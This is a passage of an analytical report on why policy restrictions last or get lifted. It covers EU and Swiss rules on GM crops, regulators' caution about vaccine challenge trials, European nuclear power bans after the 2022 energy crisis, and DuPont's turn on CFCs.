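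National bans proved harder to remove. The Commission could order a country to lift its ban unless ministers rejected the order by a qualified majority. In June 2005 they rejected eight such orders at once, and in 2009 they rejected orders to lift Austrian and Hungarian bans. Governments that were divided over authorising GM crops still agreed to let one another refuse them. Some were presumably defending national discretion more than opposing the crops.

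### Nineteen governments against maize 1507

The American company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell seed for maize 1507, which makes its own insecticide. The European Commission authorised imports of the maize for feed in 2005, but the decision on growing it took much longer. According to Agence Europe's *Despite overwhelming political opposition of Council, TC 1507 will be cultivated* (2014), national experts held an inconclusive vote in 2009, and the Commission then did not send the matter to ministers, although the law required it to. Pioneer sued in 2010, an EU court ruled for the company in September 2013, and ministers voted on 11 February 2014.

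Each country then had a fixed number of votes, weighted loosely by population. A qualified majority required 260 of the 352 votes. The table shows the result, with approximate shares of the EU's population in 2014.

| Position | Countries | Votes | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 19, including France, Italy and Poland | 210 | 53% |
| In favour | Spain, Britain, Sweden, Finland, Estonia | 77 | 25% |
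| Abstained | Germany, Belgium, Portugal, Czech Republic | 65 | 22% |

The opponents had 210 votes and needed 260 to reject the maize. Germany, which had 29 votes, abstained, as did three countries with 12 each. Those three could have raised the total only to 246, but Germany and any two of them would have raised it to 263. Germany abstained because its coalition parties disagreed, and German governments customarily abstain in Brussels when that happens.

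The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *Lobbycracy showcase* (2014) that abstaining amounted to voting in favour. That was true under the rules in force, because a deadlock passed the decision to the Commission, which had proposed approval. If the rules had instead rejected any crop without a qualified majority in favour, the same votes would have defeated the maize, which received only 77 of the 260 votes needed.

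Since November 2014, a qualified majority has required at least 55% of the member states (15 of the present 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The nineteen opponents made up 68% of the states but only 53% of the population, so they would have failed under this rule too. Adding Germany alone would have brought them to about 69% of the population, enough for a rejection. Adding the other three abstainers instead would have brought them only to about 59%. Deadlock is still easy, because four or more states with over 35% of the population can prevent a decision either way by abstaining.

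France urged the Commission not to put its proposal to a vote. Hungary's minister warned that overriding so many governments shortly before European elections would help the extreme right. He also read out a declaration from June 1999, in which the Commission had promised to avoid opposing a predominant view among ministers on sensitive matters. Tonio Borg, the health commissioner, replied that the declaration was not binding. He said that EFSA had issued six favourable opinions and that the Commission now had no choice but to authorise the maize.

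Nevertheless, the Commission did not authorise maize 1507, so DW's *EU allows corn called TC1507* was premature. Member states voted again in 2017, in committee and on appeal. Both votes ended in deadlock, and the Commission still did not approve the maize. It had already met its obligation under the 2013 judgment, which was to send a proposal to ministers. Approval also carried a legal risk, because a court had recently struck down the Commission's approval of a GM potato called Amflora. According to a Greenpeace statement carried in EUbusiness' *Record number of EU countries opposes Commission plan*, the court did so because the Commission had substantially altered its proposal without consulting national experts again. Greenpeace accused the Commission of making the same mistake with maize 1507.

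On paper, deadlock therefore led to approval. For imported feed it usually did, perhaps because European livestock farmers depended on foreign soya and had good reason to complain about delay. For crops grown in Europe, the Commission mostly responded to deadlock by waiting longer, and only a company willing to sue could put pressure on it to act.

### The opt-out of 2015

In 2010 the Commission proposed letting each country ban the cultivation of crops that the EU had approved. Ministers became more favourable to the idea during the debate on maize 1507, and it became law in 2015. A country may now ask to be excluded from an approval while the application is pending. If the company doesn't object, the exclusion is automatic. Otherwise the country can pass its own ban for reasons such as farming policy, land use or economic effects. It no longer has to claim that the crop is dangerous, which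 was the weak point of the older bans.

By the October 2015 deadline for crops already approved or under review, seventeen countries and four regions in Belgium and the United Kingdom had asked for exclusions covering all their territory. The companies did not object, so many governments obtained by letter what the nineteen had failed to obtain in the Council. The Commission had hoped that governments able to exclude the crops from their own territory would stop opposing approvals for everyone else, but the 2017 votes suggest that they didn't.

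A government can keep one of these bans indefinitely without doing anything further. Austria still forbids its farmers to grow older kinds of GM crop, according to a conservative politician's press release, APA-OTS's *Bernhuber pocht auf praxistaugliche Umsetzung bei neuen Züchtungsmethoden* (2026). However, a 2026 EU law treats certain gene-edited plants like conventionally bred ones, so Austrian farmers will be allowed to grow them from mid-July 2028, according to APA-OTS's *NGT-AT* (2026).

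### Switzerland's renewable moratorium

Switzerland is not in the EU, and its restriction on GM crops has an expiry date. In November 2005, 55% of voters approved a five-year moratorium, against the wishes of the government, parliament and the main business associations. The moratorium went into the constitution and was due to end on 27 November 2010. Parliament has since extended it five times, to November 2013 and then to the end of 2017, 2021, 2025 and 2030.

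The Swiss moratorium has lasted more than twenty years, even though a restriction that lapses without a new majority should be the least durable kind. This is partly because extending it was easier than creating it. The original needed a majority of both voters and cantons, but parliament could extend it by ordinary law, and opponents would have had to collect signatures to force a public vote.

The reasons for extending the moratorium also changed. In 2009 the government proposed three more years to "win time" for developing a scientific basis for decisions (Swiss Federal Council, *GMO-free agriculture*, 2009). In 2012 a national research programme reported that it had found no harm to health or the environment from genetic modification itself, and only small economic benefits for Swiss farmers. Parliament still extended the moratorium after these findings.

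By the 2020s the dispute was over gene editing, which can alter a plant without adding foreign genes. A narrow majority in the upper house wanted to exempt such plants, while the lower house wanted to keep them under the moratorium. According to naturalsciences.ch's *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*, the two houses agreed to extend the moratorium to 2025 and ordered the government to draft separate rules for the new methods. Supporters kept the full moratorium for four more years but had to accept work on a law that could narrow it. Their opponents had this opening because the moratorium was due to expire.

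The Swiss government was supposed to deliver its proposal by mid-2024 but was late, and the delay became the argument for extending the genetic engineering moratorium again. Swissinfo reported that without an extension there would have been a "legal vacuum". A parliamentary committee suggested two more years, and the government asked for five. The lower house approved five years by 153 votes to 42, with one abstention, according to blue News' *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. Swissinfo reported no votes against and two abstentions in the upper house.

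Such margins suggest that many legislators saw renewal as the easy choice. Even without the moratorium, a GM crop would have needed to pass a three-stage authorisation, so letting the moratorium expire would have caused disputes without soon putting any GM crop in the fields. The moratorium was also popular. VLOG, a German trade association for GM-free food, reports in *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering* that 79% of respondents supported an extension in a 2021 survey for a website financed by Syngenta and Bayer. Both companies sell seed and probably did not want that result, which makes it more believable.

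Switzerland also had little incentive to let the moratorium lapse. The moratorium forbids commercial growing but allows field trials and the sale of GM food and feed. *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, by the government's biosafety experts (SECB), lists one authorised soya and three authorised types of maize. The two biggest supermarket chains, Coop and Migros, have chosen not to sell food from older kinds of GM crop. Switzerland shows that a renewable moratorium can last for decades when letting it expire is awkward and few people want the product. Renewals would test the moratorium more if farmers stood to make a lot of money from GM crops.

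That test may be coming. Coop and Migros now belong to an association that wants gene-edited plants allowed, according to Buhl's *EU lockert Gentechnik-Regeln*. The government's draft law, which went out for consultation in 2025, would permit these plants after a risk assessment and require labelling. The industry association scienceindustries complains in *Following the adoption of EU rules on new breeding methods* (2026) that the draft's conditions would make the methods practically unusable. Campaigners want stricter rules, and in February 2026 they submitted a popular initiative to put some into the constitution. They claimed over 133,000 signatures, according to Marjanović's *New initiative wants to ban genetically modified meat* (2026), but the authorities found about 96,200 valid ones, fewer than the 100,000 required.

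The organisers say local authorities certified at least 5,000 more signatures, which then went missing. SRF's *Lebensmittelschutz-Initiative* reports that they filed a criminal complaint and were considering an appeal to the Federal Court. The moratorium runs to the end of 2030, and its supporters will again need a majority in both houses to extend it.

### Regulators and the blame for delay

Regulators can keep a restriction in place without a vote, because they usually have more to fear from approving something than from refusing it. AI Impacts gives the human challenge trial as its main medical example.

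In an ordinary vaccine trial, half the volunteers get the vaccine, half get a placebo, and the researchers wait for people to fall ill. Pfizer gave injections to more than 43,000 people in its COVID-19 trial and needed almost four months to reach the 170 cases in its final analysis. In a challenge trial, researchers infect the volunteers on purpose, so they can find out within weeks, and with a much smaller group, whether a vaccine works. Researchers had already run at least 60 challenge trials, with 25 different pathogens, between 1970 and 2018, according to AI Impacts.

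Yet the first COVID-19 challenge trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. British researchers began infecting 36 young adults in March 2021, three months after Britain approved its first vaccine, to find a suitable dose of virus rather than to test a vaccine. AI Impacts thinks challenge trials in 2020 might have made vaccines available more than a month earlier. It attributes the rarity of such trials to ethical objections, which review boards at hospitals and universities enforce.

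Such a board is more likely to be blamed for a death in a trial it approved than for deaths caused by delay. If a healthy 25-year-old died in a trial, reporters would ask who had approved it. People who died because a vaccine came a month later would never know that a faster trial had been possible, and their families would have nobody in particular to blame. AI Impacts isn't sure whether anyone designed the system this way or whether it is a by-product of politics, where blame is generally more useful than credit.

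Still, incentives explain only part of the delay. In 2020 doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill, so a board that cared only about its patients might also have hesitated. Researchers had to manufacture a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose before they could test any vaccine. The virus was also spreading so fast that ordinary trials finished quickly. A British ethics committee approved the challenge trial when researchers applied.

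Regulators can also come under pressure for being slow. In December 2020, Europeans could see people in Britain and America getting a vaccine that they couldn't have. European politicians pressed the EU's medicines agency to hurry, and it brought its meeting on the Pfizer vaccine forward by eight days. The asymmetry in blame is probably strongest when nobody can point to a country that has already benefited.

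### Veto players and policy feedback

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis offers a general explanation of why some policies are hard to change. He uses the term "veto players" for the people and institutions that must agree to a change, such as a president, a parliamentary chamber or a coalition party. A new policy can replace the existing one only if every veto player prefers it. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that meet this condition the winset. The existing policy is more stable when the winset is smaller.

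Suppose that restrictions run from 0 (anything goes) to 10 (a complete ban), and that three veto players would ideally like 3, 5 and 8. Each prefers whatever is closest to its own ideal. If the law stands at 6, the player at 8 will refuse to loosen it and the other two will refuse to tighten it. No alternative can win the agreement of all three, so the winset is empty, and the same is true of any law between 3 and 8. A law at 10 is unstable, because all three would rather have 8. Adding a fourth player at 4 would not change the stable range, but adding one at 9 would extend it to 9. The range depends on the distance between the most extreme veto players, so adding a player matters only if it increases that distance.

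Tsebelis's veto player theory fits the Council well, since Austria and Spain want very different things. It doesn't explain what happened after the Council deadlocked. The Commission could then approve a crop by itself, and it approved maize for import but not the same maize for cultivation in Europe. The number and preferences of the governments were the same, so the difference must lie in the consequences each approval would have had for the Commission. Switzerland is also awkward for the theory. The moratorium there ends if no law passes, so veto players should have endangered it. It survived because the two houses mostly agreed and settled their one serious disagreement with a bargain. The theory can accommodate that, but only once we know what the players want, which is often hard to predict.

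Paul Pierson's explanation, policy feedback, concerns how a policy affects the people who live under it. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), he showed that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social spending much less than they had hoped, partly because existing programmes had created large groups with benefits to defend. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) applies similar reasoning to reforms that benefit the general public but harm organised interests. After the United States simplified its taxes in 1986, Congress gradually added new exemptions. But airline deregulation lasted because airlines rebuilt their businesses around it and Congress had abolished the agency that set fares.

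The history of GM crops gives both authors some support. Austria now has one of Europe's largest organic and GM-free food sectors, and its producers have reason to defend the restrictions. BASF, which developed the Amflora potato, moved its plant-science headquarters to the United States in 2012 and stopped developing GM crops for Europe, so one likely opponent of the restrictions had less reason to fight them. But such feedback takes years to build up, and the 1999 halt began before there was much of a GM-free industry to defend it.

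Groups that benefit from a restriction may also change their minds, as Coop and Migros have over gene editing, or they may lose. Schuller (2026) reported in *Gentech* that the Swiss association for GM-free food complained that the EU had adopted its 2026 law despite broad resistance from farmers, consumer groups and environmentalists. Challenge trials fit policy feedback worst of all, because no industry profits from their absence and no voters campaign to keep them rare. The review boards that restrain them grew out of older medical scandals, such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The professional norms that followed have lasted without an organised group that gains from them.

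## Nuclear power bans under pressure from energy security and climate goals

Going without GM crops cost the average European almost nothing, but a country that gives up nuclear power has to get its electricity some other way, and in 2022 the alternatives became very expensive. Nuclear bans are therefore a harder test of how a restriction holds up against a rival aim, a public goal that the restriction hinders. Here the rival aims are a secure supply of affordable energy and lower carbon emissions.

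The six European countries in the table all restricted nuclear power between 1978 and 2017, and all went through the 2022 energy crisis. They now have quite different policies, although none has started building a new reactor.

| Country | Restriction | Reactors running in January 2022 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Ban after a 1978 referendum, in the constitution since 1999 | 0 | Ban stands |
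| Sweden | Phase-out after a 1980 referendum | 6 | Parliament abandoned the phase-out in 2010 and relaxed the limits on new reactors from 2024 |
| Italy | No plants after referendums in 1987 and 2011 | 0 | A law of September 2026 prepares a return |
| Belgium | Phase-out law of 2003 | 7 | Parliament repealed the law in May 2025; 2 reactors still run |
| Germany | Phase-out laws of 2002 and 2011 | 3 | Complete since April 2023 |
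| Switzerland | Ban on new plants, approved by voters in 2017 | 4 | Parliament voted to lift the ban in June 2026; voters decide in February 2027 |

### Two accidents and a gas shortage

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. L'Identità's *Il nucleare non è più un tabù* describes how health warnings and fears about food made the distant accident a concern in Italian homes. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Fukushima, in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within four months Germany had set closing dates for all its reactors, the Swiss government had decided not to replace its own, and Italians had voted down a return to nuclear power. Both accidents were trigger events like those in the dispute over GM food, except that here the technology itself caused the damage.

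Within a year, rising gas prices had steeply increased the pressure to keep reactors running. Russia cut its gas deliveries to Europe around the time it invaded Ukraine, and in August 2022 wholesale gas briefly cost more than 300 euros per megawatt-hour, compared with about 20 in an ordinary year. Electricity prices rose too, because in European wholesale markets every generator receives the price of the most expensive plant needed to meet demand, which often burns gas. Such a plant uses about two megawatt-hours of gas to make one of electricity, so gas at 300 euros means electricity at 600 or more, while the cost of running a reactor stays about the same.

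Wars in the Middle East raised energy prices again in 2026. But the energy crisis both helped and hurt the case for nuclear power. In 2022 the French company EDF had to shut many of its reactors because of corrosion and delayed maintenance, and French nuclear output fell to its lowest level in more than thirty years. Italy and Switzerland, which both buy French electricity, lost some of their usual supply when gas was most expensive.

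### Italy's two votes and its new law

In November 1987 Italians voted on three questions about nuclear power. On the question about siting plants, turnout was 65.1% and about 80.6% voted for repeal, according to La Voce di Venezia's *Nucleare, Senato approva legge delega*. A referendum of this kind can only repeal existing rules, and repealing these did not make nuclear power illegal. The government still treated the result as a vote against nuclear power, and Italy's last two plants closed in 1990.

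Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law in 2009 to restart nuclear power in Italy. After Fukushima it announced a moratorium of at least a year, but a referendum on the law still went ahead in June 2011, and 94% of voters chose to repeal it.

The 94% figure exaggerates how united Italians were. A repeal referendum is valid only if more than half the electorate votes, so supporters of nuclear power had good reason to stay at home. About 55% voted. Grandi (2026) recalls in *Nucleare* that the same ballot also covered water privatisation and a law that let Berlusconi postpone his court appearances, which probably drew out people who cared more about those questions. Roughly half of all eligible Italians voted against nuclear power in 2011, and later polls should be compared with that share rather than the 94%.

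Giorgia Meloni's right-wing government took up the idea again in 2023. Its bill passed the lower house on 4 June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, with 8 abstentions, and the Senate on 23 September by 81 to 51, with 7 abstentions. The law gives the government twelve months to write decrees on building, running and dismantling plants and managing their waste. It does not authorise a plant or designate a site (Pagella Politica, *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato*, 2026).

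The Italian government hopes nuclear power will both protect the economy from price shocks and replace fossil fuels. It estimates that getting at least 11% of Italy's energy from nuclear power could save 17 billion euros in decarbonisation costs by 2050, according to Reuters' *Italian Parliament backs Meloni’s plan to restart nuclear power*. The energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, told AP (2026) that electricity demand could grow by at least 30% within about a decade. Both figures are forecasts by people promoting the plan, and the saving depends heavily on what the reactors cost.

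Ministers also say that advances in technology and safety have made the 1987 vote obsolete. They are counting mainly on small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build mostly in factories. Each would produce up to about 300 megawatts, a third or less of a large modern reactor's output. Grandi, who wants a third referendum, replies that these reactors still work by fission, like the ones voters rejected. He also cites a 2012 Constitutional Court ruling, which he reads as allowing parliament to bring back a repealed law only if the political situation has changed and the new law deals with something different.

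The legal objection looks weak because the 2012 ruling concerned rules on local public services that Berlusconi's government had largely restored two months after voters repealed them, whereas the nuclear law came fifteen years and three general elections after the last vote. Grandi's point about the technology is stronger. Engineers have good reasons to expect smaller reactors to be easier to cool in an emergency, but no company has a proven commercial fleet of them in Europe, so the government is asking Italians to set aside their old votes on the basis of expected rather than demonstrated safety.

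Opponents could try to force a third referendum, but they would again need more than half the electorate to vote, and only about 30% took part in the referendums of June 2025. In 1987 and 2011, the memory of a recent accident helped raise turnout. Without one, turnout could be too low to overturn the new law.

### A national majority and a local one

Polls published around the time of the parliamentary debates found narrow to moderate support. In June 2026 Demopolis asked whether a return to "new-generation" nuclear power would be right in the current economic situation, and 51% thought it right and 42% wrong (*Ritorno alle centrali nucleari in Italia?*). The polling firm Only Numbers found about 55% in favour of next-generation plants. In a Youtrend poll, 57% viewed the government's plan positively and 31% negatively, according to Open's *Ritorno al nucleare, cosa pensano i giovani?* (2026).

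Support fell sharply, to 35%, when Demopolis asked about "the construction of a nuclear power plant in the province where you live". Nearly 60% were against. Other pollsters have found that distance makes a large difference. In 2023, 30% of Italians told SWG they would accept a plant within 100 kilometres of home, and in 2024, 18% told Ipsos they would accept one within 10 kilometres.

People who have lived beside a plant are less worried. In 2025, researchers at the Politecnico di Milano surveyed residents within 10 kilometres of Italy's four former plants. Il Riformista's *Indagine sul nucleare in Italia* reports that 52% of the whole sample supported nuclear power and would still support it if a new plant were built on the old site. Some of that may be selection, since people who hated living near a reactor could have moved away. The result still suggests that the government would meet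 the least resistance near the former plants.

Youtrend and Demopolis both found that over three quarters of right-wing voters support nuclear power, but their results for progressive parties differ. Youtrend found 55% support among these parties' voters, whereas Demopolis found 28% among Democratic Party voters, 14% among Five Star voters and 9% among Green and Left voters. Any weighted average of the three Demopolis figures would be at most 28%. Youtrend may count smaller pro-nuclear parties as progressive, and it asked a different question, but neither seems enough to explain the gap. It is therefore unclear whether the centre-left politicians who opposed the law were following their voters.

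### Switzerland prepares to vote again

In May 2017, 58% of Swiss voters approved an energy law that banned new nuclear plants but let the existing ones run as long as they were safe. Six months earlier, voters had rejected fixed closing dates. The four remaining reactors still supply about 30% of Swiss electricity.

Campaigners for nuclear power then launched a popular initiative called "Stop the Blackout", which would put security of supply in the constitution and permit all climate-friendly ways of generating electricity. The government opposed the initiative but offered a counter-proposal that would only lift the building ban. Parliament passed the counter-proposal in June 2026. The energy minister, Albert Rösti, argued that Switzerland had to keep the nuclear option open to guarantee its long-term supply, according to Euronews' *Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction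 of new nuclear plants* (2026).

On 6 October opponents submitted nearly 131,800 signatures against the change, far more than the 50,000 they needed to force a public vote. The vote will take place on 28 February 2027, and the ban remains in force until then.

Winter electricity dominates the debate, because Swiss rivers and solar panels produce less when demand is highest. The FDP, a liberal party campaigning for a Yes, says the country must import up to 12% of its needs. Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026) puts the shortfall for the winter of 2025–26 at 6.8 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of winter consumption. Both figures probably describe the same imports, since 6.8 terawatt-hours is about 12% of Switzerland's annual consumption. That winter was unusual. The large, old reactor at Gösgen was out of service for much of it, which caused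 part of the shortfall that supporters want new reactors to fill.

The Swiss People's Party (SVP) and the FDP want to lift the ban, while the Social Democrats, Greens and Green Liberals want to keep it. The Centre party, whose minister Doris Leuthard led the turn away from nuclear power in 2011, struggled to decide. In November 2026 it removed a sentence endorsing the ban from its website (Vuichard, 2026, *AKW-Streit bei der Mitte*). Its delegates then voted by 134 to 85, with 13 abstentions, to recommend a No to lifting the ban (AWP, *Die Mitte will keine neuen Atomkraftwerke zulassen*).

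The institute gfs.bern surveyed 1,015 voters in March and April 2026 for the electricity industry's association. SRF's *Atomkraft* reports that 50% clearly or somewhat supported the counter-proposal and 44% opposed it. The margin of error was 3.1 points, so this does not establish the majority that the article describes, and the survey was taken before the real campaign. The initiative had 55% support, up from 46% a year earlier. Some of its extra support may have little to do with reactors, because its text also promises a secure supply, which hardly anyone opposes.

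### Germany let its reactors go and Belgium kept two

Germany had already changed course on nuclear power twice before the energy crisis. Social Democrats and Greens legislated a phase-out in 2002. Angela Merkel's government of conservatives and liberals extended the reactors' operating lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after Fukushima and set the end of 2022 as the deadline for closing the last reactors.

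By that date Germany had lost its Russian gas, which had made up more than half of its gas imports. The liberals, now governing with the Social Democrats and Greens, wanted to run the last three reactors into 2024. The Greens would accept only a short extension for two of them. Chancellor Olaf Scholz ordered all three to keep running until 15 April 2023, and they closed that day. In a survey for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans called the decision to leave nuclear power wrong and 34% called it right.

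The restriction survived an energy crisis that had turned most of the public against it, partly because closure was the default. The reactors' right to generate electricity was due to expire without any further decision, so their supporters needed a new majority in parliament to extend it, and the Greens could deny them one. The reactors also supplied only about 6% of German electricity by then. Their owners had spent a decade preparing to close them and had not ordered new fuel. The law had also excused the owners from a major safety review due in 2019 because the plants were about to shut.

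Friedrich Merz, the conservative who became chancellor in 2025, has called Germany's nuclear phase-out a mistake, but he governs with the Social Democrats and hasn't reversed it. The former operators say they don't want to restart their plants, and demolition is well under way. In October 2025 engineers blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen, where the last reactor had closed less than four years earlier.

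Belgium's law of 2003 banned new nuclear plants and limited each existing reactor to forty years of operation. Parliament started making exceptions long before the gas crisis, granting ten more years to one reactor in 2013 and to two others in 2015. In March 2022, within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, a government that included both green parties agreed to keep the two newest reactors running until 2035. In May 2025, under a new government without the greens, parliament repealed the law by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions.

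Two more Belgian reactors closed in the autumn of 2025 despite the repeal, because Engie, their owner, had not prepared to run them longer and didn't want to. Engie had agreed to extend the two newest reactors only after the Belgian state took a half share in them and limited what the company would pay for nuclear waste.

### Sweden's gradual retreat and Austria's consensus

Sweden held its referendum in March 1980, a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in the United States. Voters could choose only among three plans for phasing out nuclear power. The winning plan, with 39% of the vote, tied the pace of closure to the country's need for electricity to maintain jobs and welfare, which provided a reason to delay the phase-out.

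Sweden's parliament set 2010 as the final year for nuclear power, but by then only two of the twelve reactors had closed. In June 2010 a centre-right majority voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors at existing sites. Another right-wing government took office in 2022 after a campaign in which electricity prices were a major issue. Southern Sweden burns little gas for electricity, but it is connected by cable to Germany and Denmark, so high prices there raise its own. The government removed the limit of ten reactors and allowed new sites from 2024.

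Austria built a complete reactor at Zwentendorf and then held a referendum in November 1978 on whether to switch it on. The No side won by fewer than 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, and some conservatives seem to have voted No hoping to get rid of him.

Austria's ban has lasted despite its accidental beginning. Parliament wrote it into law within weeks, and Chernobyl later turned an almost even split into near consensus. In 1999 parliament voted unanimously to put the ban in the constitution, so lifting it would now take a two-thirds majority. Before the war in Ukraine, Austria got about 80% of its gas from Russia, a larger share than Germany did, yet no party in parliament has made repeal its policy.

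### Why the same crisis had different results

Journalists often attribute Italy's change of mind to fading memories of Chernobyl and the arrival of a new generation. Polls partly support this explanation. In SWG's national sample, 63% of Italians under 30 supported nuclear power, compared with 47% of those over 55. But 60% of older people who remember living near a working plant supported it. They had heard the same news in 1986 as everyone else, so the accident evidently mattered less to people with experience of an ordinary reactor.

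Generational change is also too slow to explain most of the shift, so most of it must have come from people changing their minds. World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026) cites a June 2021 poll in which only a third of Italians favoured reconsidering nuclear power. Five years later about half or more supported it, though the questions were not identical. Deaths and new voters replace roughly 7% of the electorate in five years. If the new voters are 16 points more favourable than the people they replace, national support rises by about one point.

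The age pattern does not hold elsewhere either. In the German survey of April 2023, people under 35 were the only age group in which more respondents called the phase-out right than wrong. The Swiss Centre party's section for members over 60 asked for a Yes to new plants but lost. Young Italians may hear nuclear power discussed as a remedy for climate change rather than as a danger left over from the Cold War.

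Energy prices and fear of shortages fit the timing much better. Among Italians in favour of a return to nuclear power, 66% told Demopolis that it would make the country less dependent on foreign energy, and a majority also expected it to hold down bills. Little more than a third thought the newest plants would be safe, which gives little support to the government's claim that better technology has made the old votes out of date. Urs Bieri of gfs.bern likewise attributes the Swiss shift to doubts about whether renewable energy will be enough. But Germany and Austria kept their restrictions even though the gas crisis hit them at least as hard as Switzerland. A price shock can produce a majority in polls for lifting a restriction, but parliament may still not vote to lift it.

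Climate goals alone seem to have put less pressure on the bans. All six countries had climate targets before 2022, and Austria kept its ban while aiming for net zero by 2040, earlier than the others. In the Swiss survey, 45% of respondents gave top priority to a secure supply, which voters now rank above climate protection and price. The targets still add pressure indirectly because they make new coal and gas plants harder to justify, which leaves fewer alternatives to nuclear power. Opponents of nuclear power say renewables are the better alternative, and three quarters of the Italian opponents surveyed by Demopolis gave this as a reason.

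Party labels are a poor predictor of whether a nuclear ban lasts. A change of governing party brought repeal in Belgium, and right-wing governments loosened the rules in Sweden and Italy. But German conservatives passed the final phase-out, and Belgian greens accepted the first extension after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In Switzerland the same four parties, allowing for a merger, have shared power throughout, although the energy ministry passed from a Social Democrat to Rösti, of the SVP, in 2023.

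A nuclear phase-out is also easier to reverse while the country still has working reactors. Extending a reactor's life provides electricity almost at once and needs no new site. In the gfs.bern survey, 79% of Swiss voters wanted the existing plants to keep running as long as they are safe, while 50% would allow new ones. Belgium could respond to the invasion within weeks because its newest reactors were still running and weren't due to close for several years. Germany had much less time, and each plant demolished under a phase-out makes the policy harder to reverse.

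Austria and Italy both depended on Russian gas, and neither had a reactor. But Austria gets about 60% of its electricity from hydropower, has a constitutional ban and has no party pressing for repeal, while Italy relies on gas for much of its electricity and needed only an ordinary majority to lift its ban. Any of these differences could be decisive, but comparing only two countries can't show which.

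### Permission to build and the decision to build

Sweden has allowed companies to replace old reactors since 2011, but costs have had much the same effect as the old restriction. No company has built a replacement, and between 2015 and 2020 owners closed four reactors because they were unprofitable. Vattenfall, the state power company, is now planning new reactors, but only after parliament agreed in 2025 to offer cheap loans and guaranteed prices.

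Italy may go the same way. EDF and its Italian partners say they want a first small reactor running there by 2035. In the Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, Michele Governatori of ECCO, an Italian climate think tank, welcomes the new rules but expects them to reveal how few private investors are interested. The Green politician Angelo Bonelli objects that very expensive plants will do nothing about today's bills (Vinciguerra, 2026, *Sì Nucleare, approvato il ddl a 40 anni dal referendum*). He is right about the timing, since even the government doesn't expect a reactor before 2033.

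Waste is another obstacle. Italy still has no permanent store for the radioactive waste from its first four plants. Officials have identified 51 suitable areas and hope to start construction in 2029, but they are having trouble persuading local communities. Among Italians who oppose a return to nuclear power, 60% mention waste.

Swiss opponents of new nuclear plants object to their cost and to how long they would take to build, and they cite a utility executive in support. The No campaign's October 2026 statement, *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (Nein zu neuen AKW, 2026), quotes the head of production at BKW, who called new plants unrealistic under today's conditions and expected costs towards the upper end of estimates of 10 to 40 billion francs. The campaign adds that a new plant would take at least twenty years to deliver any electricity and would need imported uranium.

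Priska Wismer-Felder, a Centre member of parliament, argues that even the prospect of new reactors could draw money away from renewables, whether or not anyone builds one, because the country can spend each franc only once. That could happen, but Sweden is a poor test of it, and it has not yet been tested in Switzerland. Supporters of lifting the ban reply that they only want to keep the option of nuclear power. AWP's *FDP lanciert Ja-Kampagne zum Kernenergiegesetz* reports the FDP's assurance that voters would have the last word on any actual project. Such a vote would be national, so people living near a site could not stop a reactor by themselves. But a utility would have to spend years and a great deal of money on planning before it knew whether the country would let it build.

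## Who pays for a restriction: industry interests, substitutes and falling costs

Companies hit by a restriction may stop fighting it. One Swiss power company calls new reactors unrealistic, and the former operators of Germany's reactors don't want them back. Companies may also move into another business, sometimes one that depends on the restriction staying in place. The American chemical company DuPont did this with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which it first defended and then helped to abolish.

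### DuPont changes sides

CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, made the bubbles in insulating foam and cleaned circuit boards. They were cheap and non-toxic, and DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation.

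DuPont asked for two or three years to do research and promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how it lost much of the business anyway. In 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other companies followed, and the US government then banned most of the remaining CFC aerosols. European governments did not, so American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market to competitors that kept selling. The lost sales left American factories with too much capacity, and CFC prices didn't rise in real terms for more than a decade.

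In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to restrict other uses of CFCs, and DuPont helped to organise an industry alliance against it. The pressure for regulation soon eased, because new scientific reports predicted much less ozone loss and the Reagan administration disliked regulation. Then in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. DuPont explained in a 1986 statement that it had thought it safe to wait for more research partly because world CFC production wasn't growing, but by then production was growing again. Two of its scientists calculated that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario, and in September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits.

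DuPont also expected to make money from the switch. CFCs had become a poor business, and the company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. The substitutes were difficult to make, so only a few large companies would compete. Customers could bear the higher price because CFCs were a small part of the cost of the products they bought. For example, if the CFCs in a $500 refrigerator cost $1, a tenfold increase would add $9. Company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part in the decision, contrary to a popular story that DuPont gave up CFCs because its patents had expired.

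Smith (1998) describes DuPont lobbying from 1986 to 1988 for a quick and then a stronger treaty. Greenpeace's hostile history, *Du Pont*, says the company told Congress in 1987 that no immediate crisis demanded "unilateral regulation". Both accounts can be true, because DuPont had learned from the aerosol ban what happened when the United States acted alone, and a treaty would bind its European competitors too. The treaty governments signed in Montreal in September 1987 was also milder than the rules the EPA wanted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, the treaty froze production at 1986 levels and then required cuts that would reach 50% by mid-1999.

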